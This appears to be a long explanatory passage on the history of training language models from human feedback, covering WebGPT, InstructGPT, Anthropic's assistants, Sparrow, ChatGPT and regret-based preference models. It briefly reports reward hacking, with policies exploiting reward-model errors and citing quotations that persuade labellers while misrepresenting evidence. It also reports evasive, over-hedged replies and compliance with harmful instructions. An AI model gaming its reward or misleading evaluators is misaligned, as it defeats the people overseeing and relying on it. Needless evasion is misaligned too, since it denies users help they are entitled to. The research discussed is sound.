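Amplification and recursive reward modelling, the 2018 proposals for supervising difficult tasks, both relied on people judging small pieces with help from models. Earlier amplification experiments had used only small algorithmic problems, but in the book project real labellers judged natural language, using the model's lower-level summaries to help them judge the higher-level ones. OpenAI called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *Summarizing books with human feedback* argued that the work was valuable for alignment mainly because the human data required does not grow in proportion to the length of the book.

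Splitting the task could introduce errors that labellers would miss. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level would see the false summary without the original text, and was instructed to judge only whether the new summary matched its input. The labeller could therefore approve a summary that repeated the error. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the book when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have made labelling harder.

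Other information gets lost even if every summary is accurate. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end.

The higher levels were also difficult to train. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, up to the first combined summary, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected several causes. One was that labellers, who could judge faster by working from a model's summaries, agreed less when those summaries were incoherent.

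A fixed program did the splitting, so the project did not test whether people or models can divide a harder task sensibly. A better system might detect an unfamiliar character in chapter two and query a model that had been given chapter one to find out who she is. One commenter on the forum page, writing as a member of the project, said the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task.

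## How was the method extended from summaries to any instruction?

OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models in the same three steps as the 2020 summarisers, but the prompts covered almost anything that customers typed. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. Anthropic and DeepMind used similar training for conversational assistants, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

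### Answering questions with a web browser

Labellers can check a summary against its source text, but the answer to an open question, such as why people consider some words rude, has no such text and may take an hour of research to check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) therefore had GPT-3 search the web and quote its sources. Labellers then judged how well the quoted passages supported the answer. This is easier than judging whether a claim is true, and the researchers could write a clear procedure for it.

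The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received a written description of the browser's state, including the question and part of the open page, and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer about a paragraph long, based on the passages it had quoted. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

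Pretraining doesn't teach a model the format of these commands, so the researchers began with about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

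They then used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and, separately, for best-of-N, both as in the summarisation work. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. With 64 attempts, the system visits many more websites and can choose among the results after seeing them. The reward model was trained mostly on data from imitation and best-of-N models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. The size of PPO's advantage also depended on the quality of the imitation model, and tuning that model carefully closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen.

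Labellers preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because both sets of answers included references and had a similar style. If a model only imitated people, its answers would not normally be preferred to theirs more than half the time, although they could be if the model avoided people's occasional mistakes.

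Quoting sources also created a new way to mislead labellers. The reward model gives higher scores to quotations that labellers find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers saw early signs of this, since the system usually answered as if a question's assumptions were true. They suggested using debate, the 2018 proposal, to train models to find evidence on both sides.

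### Where the instructions came from

WebGPT was still trained for a single task, but customers used GPT-3 for many. GPT-3 was trained to predict how a web page continues rather than to follow instructions, and a request on a web page is often followed by another request. When researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while the largest InstructGPT model wrote the story.

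The InstructGPT project (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) needed realistic instructions. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers wrote the first ones. They chose some tasks freely, wrote others with worked examples, and based the rest on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations alone and released a test version in early 2021. Most of the later prompts came from customers who tried it on a web page called the Playground. A notice told them that OpenAI might train models on their prompts.

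The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed training prompts that contained personal information, and tested the models only on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. The table shows how many prompts they used in each stage of training.

| Stage | Written by labellers | From customers | Total | What labellers provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
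| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In about 46% of the prompts, customers asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and summarisation only 4%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Some prompts were sensitive, so candidates took a screening test. They had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, write good replies to sensitive prompts, and name the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise offensive speech. As in 2020, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a chat room. The labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as researchers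 had with each other on summaries.

### Learning from rankings

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so a labeller who reads one prompt and ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons. The 33,207 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. The whole 2020 summarisation dataset had about 65,000.

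These comparisons overlap heavily. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass, memorising its training examples and getting worse at predicting new ones. Each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in that pass.

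They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single update. With K answers to a prompt x, the loss for that prompt is

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the preferred answer in a pair and y_l the other, and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the 2017 Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over each prompt's pairs. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The method also takes less compute, because the reward model processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

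Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict labellers' choices better, but its training was unstable and PPO would have needed much more compute. With a fixed reward model, the researchers could compare policies of different sizes more fairly than the 2020 project had.

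During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 256,000 answers to customer prompts, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained without a penalty or with β = 2, and the highest ratings to those with β between 0.01 and 0.02.

### How people judged the answers

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which often needs a carefully written prompt, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and they chose the one with the highest reward model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time (±4 points). The results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself.

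InstructGPT also made up facts less often. On closed-domain tasks, where an answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of its answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The evidence on other kinds of truthfulness is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. But the results section calls the improvements in human ratings "small but significant", and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On a test of offensive language, InstructGPT produced toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. It showed no improvement without that request or on tests of social bias.

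Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only to please the labellers who trained them. They hired new labellers from the same companies, without the screening test, who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so they had not just learned the habits of particular people. Both checks used people from the same hiring pool, so they are weaker evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

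Other researchers had also taught models to follow instructions, by fine-tuning them on collections of public language tasks, such as FLAN and T0, with an instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

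### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning?

Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT learned from demonstrations and then from a reward model. The researchers also tested a model trained only on demonstrations. Labellers ranked it above GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the added prefix, and ranked the models trained with reinforcement learning higher still. In direct comparisons, the largest InstructGPT model beat the demonstration-only model of the same size 73% of the time.

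The Bradley-Terry rule gives a rough estimate of how much the demonstrations and reinforcement learning each contributed. The final model's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, and its 73% win rate over the supervised model to a gap of about 1.0. The remaining 0.7 would be the supervised model's lead over GPT-3, enough to win about 67% of the time. By this estimate, reinforcement learning contributed somewhat more than the demonstrations. But the rule doesn't fit these results exactly. The final model's 71% win rate over GPT-3 with the prefix implies that the prefixed version should score slightly above the supervised model, although labellers ranked it below.

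The 73% figure may also overstate what reinforcement learning itself added. The tests used customers' prompts, but labellers wrote nearly 90% of the supervised model's training prompts. InstructGPT was trained on 31,144 customer prompts, and its reward model on 26,584, so some of its advantage may come from this closer match to the test. InstructGPT also started from a separate supervised model that had made two passes through the demonstrations, while the one it was compared with had made 16.

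Supervised training of the largest model on the demonstrations took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second). Training InstructGPT took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Since labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's customers would currently gain more from this kind of training than from larger models.

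### The alignment tax

Training on human preferences made the models worse at some other tasks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to use models without this training.

To reduce the loss, they mixed ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning. While PPO adjusted the policy to earn more reward, a second set of updates trained it to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. The policy π was trained to maximise

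average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first part is the penalised reward from the 2019 project, with the supervised model as the reference model ρ. In the second part, z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ controls how much predicting that text counts. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy wrote. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

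The table gives scores for 175-billion-parameter models given no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the continuation of a passage that makes sense. The translation score is BLEU. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning without pretraining updates | InstructGPT |
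|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Pretraining updates recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. They hardly helped on DROP, where most of the loss had already appeared in the model trained only on demonstrations. That model probably still had the underlying ability, because with worked examples in the prompt it scored 35.9 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect a change in how the models respond to questions without examples.

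Strengthening the KL penalty, which seemed a simpler solution, did not fully restore scores on SQuAD and DROP. The researchers tested this on the smallest model, with GPT-3 as the reference model and β at up to 100 times its normal value, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty is calculated only on answers to customers' prompts, which may explain why it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require.

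Mixing in pretraining text barely affected labellers' preferences. But that text contains some of the behaviour the training was meant to remove, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that training on it could make that behaviour more likely. They suggested filtering the text for offensive content first.

### Why the labellers' priorities changed

A good summary rarely harmed anyone, but the most helpful answer to an open instruction can be harmful, for example when somebody asks for abusive messages. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

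The researchers say that the evaluation reflected what they really cared about, and that they left refusals out of the training because these required difficult decisions. Whether a text does harm depends on where it is used. Offensive sentences are harmful coming from a customer service chatbot but useful for training a filter to detect them. Labellers could not see what customers planned to do with an answer. A model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. The researchers expected applications to need different limits, which customers might have to set themselves.

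Even in the evaluation, labellers could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Because of this change, the reported win rates measure something slightly different from what the reward model learned, so they are less likely to reflect only skill at pleasing the training labellers. The difference may have been small, however, since most prompts probably involved no conflict. The training priorities had a clear effect on prompts that did. When researchers told the largest models to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's text had an average toxicity score of 0.40 on an automatic detector, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that following harmful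 instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that this happened because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also went along with false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Its training data contained few questions with false assumptions.

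Choosing the best answer to any request also involves more personal judgement than choosing the best summary. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the models with a particular group of people, not with human values in general. That group included the labellers, the researchers who wrote their instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The customers mostly came from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data could not show where people disagreed about them.

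### From single answers to conversation

InstructGPT could answer a prompt that contained a conversation, but its training rewarded one answer at a time. Anthropic's researchers, who included Amodei and Brown from the 2017 team, studied conversation directly. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued that an assistant is a good subject for alignment research because people can ask it anything, and so can discover many ways it fails. They proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and the InstructGPT team adopted a similar framework.

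One group of researchers began without reinforcement learning. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. When the group put these conversations before a user's question, a pretrained language model answered in the same manner. It often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a request.

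A prompt of that length takes up space and computing time in every conversation. The researchers therefore used what they called context distillation, training a new copy of the model to give each token, without the prompt, the probability that the original model gave it with the prompt. One of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 will probably continue with 64. Fine-tuning a model on that list makes it more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't make it likely to begin its next text with 64. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little.

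The prompt made smaller models worse at programming but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores at every model size on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Large models therefore lost almost no ability from this mild form of alignment.

Askell and colleagues also studied when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. They found a large benefit for tasks in which quality varies by degrees, such as summarisation, and almost none when a result is either right or wrong, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Most of what people ask of an assistant is the first kind of task, so this result supported using comparisons.

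For their own comparisons, Askell and colleagues built a chat window that showed two replies to each message. Labellers picked the better one and continued the conversation. In about 6,000 such choices between models, labellers' preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters but changed little between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable. They thought that labellers with brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly could not tell them apart.

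### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm

Anthropic's next project added reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by collecting separate comparisons for each. For helpfulness, labellers asked for help with any text-only task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, a kind of testing known as red-teaming. The researchers mostly let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI had written detailed definitions.

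A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained only to avoid harm, for instance, favoured evasive replies that a person seeking help would reject. Reward models trained on both kinds learned to distinguish between them, and larger ones did so better. The resulting assistant was helpful with ordinary requests and much harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained for helpfulness alone.

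Each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse reply, so it deteriorated as it went on. Choosing the worse reply let the researchers explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but gave the reward model few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues thought this caused subtle problems in training and was probably not the best way to teach good behaviour. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model to teach harmlessness.

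Bai and colleagues also retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week, then had labellers talk to the new policy. This schedule falls between the continuous collection of 2019 and the large batches of 2020. As the policy improved, labellers compared better replies, which taught the reward model to distinguish good replies from very good ones. Labellers clearly preferred the assistants trained this way. The researchers also ran a test with the amount of data held constant, to check that the benefit did not simply come from more comparisons.

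Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write good assistant replies, and labellers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. They advise caution because the test contained no attempts to provoke the model and may not represent real use.

To see how far they could trust the reward model, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

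Anthropic's results on the alignment tax differed from OpenAI's. After training, small models did worse on a range of benchmarks, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it contained some. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus". Anthropic did not test on SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT had lost most, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's procedure was also simpler. It started from a model trained by context distillation and skipped both the imitation of labellers' demonstrations and the pretraining updates.

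DeepMind split the labellers' task further for Sparrow, a dialogue system described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Amelia Glaese and colleagues replaced the general idea of harm with 23 written rules, such as not making threats. Labellers tried to make the system break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. Researchers could therefore see what was wrong with a reply, which they can't learn from a choice between two replies. One reward model learned to predict the judgements about rules, with the rule as part of its input, and another learned which replies people preferred. Like WebGPT, Sparrow could show labellers evidence from a web search, and this evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

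### The training of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT trained with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. For the demonstrations, labellers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use a model's suggested replies to help write the assistant's part. OpenAI then mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form.

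To train the reward model, labellers ranked two or more replies by quality, this time using material from their own conversations with the chatbot. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, training started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series and ended with PPO.

Conversations let labellers judge behaviour that a single answer can't show, such as whether the system corrects itself when somebody points out a mistake, or gives in to a harmful request on the third attempt. OpenAI said that the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been weak at challenging premises and rejecting requests. These abilities may also have come partly from labellers writing the assistant's side of conversations, which let them demonstrate a refusal or a correction directly.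 OpenAI's announcement included no experiments that separate the two effects.

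## What stayed the same across the settings, and what did each one change?

The table compares the main experiments in the four papers that took the method from simulated robots to general instructions.

| | 2017: robots and games | 2019: first text tasks | 2020: summaries | 2022: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the labeller sees | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four continuations or summaries of one text | Two summaries of one post | Four to nine answers to one prompt |
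| Starting policy | Random weights | Pretrained GPT-2 | Model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Human labels | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 per summary task | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
| Collection | Online | Online and offline | Batches | Mostly on answers from supervised models |
| Unit of reward | One time step | Whole text | Whole summary | Whole answer |
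| Optimiser | TRPO and A2C | PPO | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
| True reward to check against | Yes, hidden from the agent | Only in a test with a review classifier | No | No |

All four papers used the same core method, though almost everything else changed. People compared samples of behaviour, a network learned to predict their choices with a logistic loss, and reinforcement learning trained a policy to score highly on that network. The score is always a single number, and it is used in place of the labeller's judgement during most of the training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut the amount of behaviour people had to judge roughly a thousandfold.

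### From many steps to one answer

A robot or Atari agent acts in a world whose rules it has to discover. Each action changes the situation, and the effect on the reward may come much later. A language model answering a prompt has a much simpler task, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. When the answer ends, the reward model scores it, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. In a contextual bandit problem, a system sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, and the choice doesn't affect the next situation.

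GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Trial and error can work with so many options only because a pretrained model gives most of its probability to fluent text.

Exploration is therefore a different problem in language. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can't learn about a room it has never reached. A language model can write any text on its first attempt, but in practice a very improbable text will never appear. Suppose the reference model gives an unusual kind of summary a probability of 10^−20, and the reward model scores it 2.3 points above ordinary summaries. With β = 0.05, the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives the unusual kind a weight of 10^−20 × exp(2.3/0.05), or 0.95, against 1 for all the ordinary ones, so the best policy would write it almost half the time. But a policy that writes a million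 summaries during training will almost certainly never produce it, unless smaller changes in the same direction also raise the score.

A language model can also answer the same prompt more than once, so labellers can compare those answers directly. The clips in 2017 usually began in different situations, because Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could return the simulator to a chosen state. They noted that this makes people's choices harder to interpret. For example, a labeller who prefers a clip of a car on an open road to one of a car stuck in traffic may be judging the road more than the driving.

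Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, the scores can't be used to tell whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. This doesn't affect the best policy, which depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

Credit assignment, working out which actions earned a reward, also changed. In 2017 the reward model gave a reward at every step, and the reinforcement learning algorithm linked these rewards to earlier actions. In the language papers, the algorithm has to divide one score among dozens of tokens, which PPO does with its value network. If the network's prediction of the final score drops from 0.5 to −0.5 when a summary names the wrong person, PPO assigns most of the blame to that name. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards that arrive late, but Stiennon and colleagues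 did not discount the score. The KL penalty is easier to divide because each token has its own share of it.

Some language tasks also have the difficulties of the earlier settings. WebGPT had no access to a web page's contents until it opened the page. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

The logistic rule comes from the study of human choice, where economists and psychologists call its general form the Luce-Shepard choice rule, after work from the late 1950s. To apply it to clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards for its steps, regardless of when those rewards occur.

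Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips differently from the summed-reward rule, which favours the clip with the higher total reward. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In another clip, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The rule favours the first clip because the scrape reduces the second clip's total, but Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the second.

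They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward the best policy would collect from a situation onwards. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

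Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a charger ten steps away, so V(start) is −10. If it takes two steps towards the charger, it loses two points and has eight steps to go, which gives a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it also loses two points but has twelve steps to go, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The summed rewards are equal, so the 2017 rule predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret rule predicts that they will choose the clip of the robot approaching the charger 98% of the time.

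When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula to remove the effect of luck. Buying a lottery ticket then still counts as a poor decision, even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested both rules on choices that people made about a deterministic grid world. The regret rule predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched people's preferences. This evidence comes from one simple setting, and the rule assumes that people recognise good play when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect that to be less true when people lack expertise.

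The regret account fits the 2017 Enduro result, in which labellers rewarded progress towards passing other cars. The car's improved prospects at the end of a clip can explain this choice, but the points scored within the clip cannot.

Summed reward also has a theoretical weakness. When two clips have the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward raises both sums equally, so comparisons can't reveal the constant, even though it can change which behaviour is best. At −1 per step the robot goes to the charger as fast as it can, while at +1 per step it stays away as long as it can. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to find a reward whose best policies are the right ones. Comparisons based on summed reward may not be enough if runs can differ in length, if people never make random errors, or if each clip is a single step.

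The 2017 experiments largely avoided the problem of the unknown constant. The researchers had removed early endings because these could reveal the goal, and this also prevented an agent from gaining reward by shortening or prolonging a run. In the language papers, each answer gets one score regardless of length, so the constant makes no difference.

In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what a reward model learns if people judge by regret but the training assumes they judge by summed reward. Their answer is the optimal advantage, which for a single step is the negative of the regret. In the charger example, a step in the right direction gets 0 and a step in the wrong direction gets −2. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards still learns to reach the charger. It should also learn more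 easily than from the true reward of −1 for every step, because each number immediately shows whether a step was right.

Knox and colleagues offer this as a reason the summed-reward assumption works well in practice even though it describes people poorly. It doesn't explain every success. In 2017, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, but the assumption was accurate in that case because the synthetic judge was designed to compare summed rewards.

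The learned values also have to be accurate. The best action in every situation should have an advantage of exactly zero. If the reward model overrates some steps enough that walking in a circle earns a small positive total, the robot can collect more reward by circling forever than by reaching the charger.

For single answers, the two accounts agree. Two complete answers to one prompt start from the same point, so V(start) is the same for both and cancels. Nothing follows the end, so V(end) is zero. Since each token's effect is also deterministic, only the difference in summed reward remains.

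The accounts can differ in conversations. Training methods such as ChatGPT's treat each reply as a separate bandit problem, as if later turns had no value. Suppose an assistant responds to a vague request with a clarifying question. The user gains nothing immediately, so a score for immediate usefulness would be low. On the regret account, a labeller also considers where the conversation is heading, so the score already includes the value of later turns and training can reasonably maximise it one reply at a time. Knox and colleagues see this as a better justification for developers' existing practice.

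According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the usual way of fine-tuning language models follows from either account, and summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to use. As the paper's title suggests, another solution is to influence people so that their choices fit the rule the training assumes. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that training people or changing the labelling screen could do this.

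### Why batches were enough for text

In 2017, agents learned badly from comparisons collected only at the start of training. By 2020, researchers could train a policy against a fixed reward model and collect new comparisons afterwards. Much of this change was due to the different starting policies.

A policy that starts out random has to move far beyond the behaviour that early comparisons cover, and a KL penalty that kept it near its start would only keep it random. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model starts much closer to the goal, so it is useful to keep the policy near that model. The best 2020 summariser ended at a KL divergence of 14 nats from its starting model. For a 48-token summary, a typical token was only about a third more probable than under the starting model, so much of what the policy wrote resembled text that labellers had already compared.

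The sources of the 2020 comparisons support this explanation. Stiennon and colleagues list which models wrote the summaries in each comparison. For their third reward model, only about 5.5% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its starting model. Light optimisation against this reward model still improved the summaries. In the final dataset, about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained this way. Ouyang and colleagues also took most of their comparisons from supervised models, and some from policies trained with PPO.

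The 2019 results also fit this explanation. Offline collection worked for the style tasks but gave worse summaries, and plain GPT-2 started further from the desired behaviour in summarisation. The explanation is an inference, because the 2020 project did not compare batch collection with online collection. Its closer supervision of labellers may also have helped.

Even in games, online collection was partly a choice, since Ibarz and colleagues updated their reward model only every 100,000 steps. Games needed many rounds of new comparisons, but the summarisation project trained only four generations of reward models. Ziegler and colleagues knew of a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation. Ziegler's group also noted that batches would make it easier to select the most informative texts for labelling, since methods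 for choosing a whole batch at once already existed.

Stiennon and colleagues explain that the KL penalty also encourages the policy to explore and stops it from settling on a single kind of answer. In the 2017 robot experiments, an entropy bonus served the same purpose.

### From watching clips to checking claims

Labellers took three to five seconds to judge a pair of clips. Comparing summaries in 2020 took minutes per pair, or thousands of hours for about 65,000 pairs. A labeller has to read the original text to check a summary, whereas a clip usually shows what they need to know about a robot's movement, apart from problems such as a misleading camera angle.

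Disagreements over how to weigh a summary's faults continued after 2019. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, partly because her mother left when she was 14. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. It covers more of the post, but she never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other says only that she may cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the story. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

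The logistic rule turns this split into a score gap of 0.29, even if each labeller was sure whether coverage or accuracy matters more. The researchers' instructions generally gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post and writing clearly than to accuracy, which favours the first summary. If the instructions had put accuracy first, the same labellers might have produced a different reward model.

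Better policies make the comparisons harder. Researchers agreed on which summary was better about 80% of the time when one came from a supervised model and the other from the person who wrote the post. Agreement was only about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning.

In 2017, contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers evaluate answers using yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer invented facts or broke a limit in the instruction. They stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use it.

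### Checking results without a true score

Most of the 2017 tasks had a reward function, hidden from the agent, that could be used to detect mistakes such as the endless volleys in Pong. This check works only when somebody has already written the goal down as a reward, so it wasn't available for the backflipping robot.

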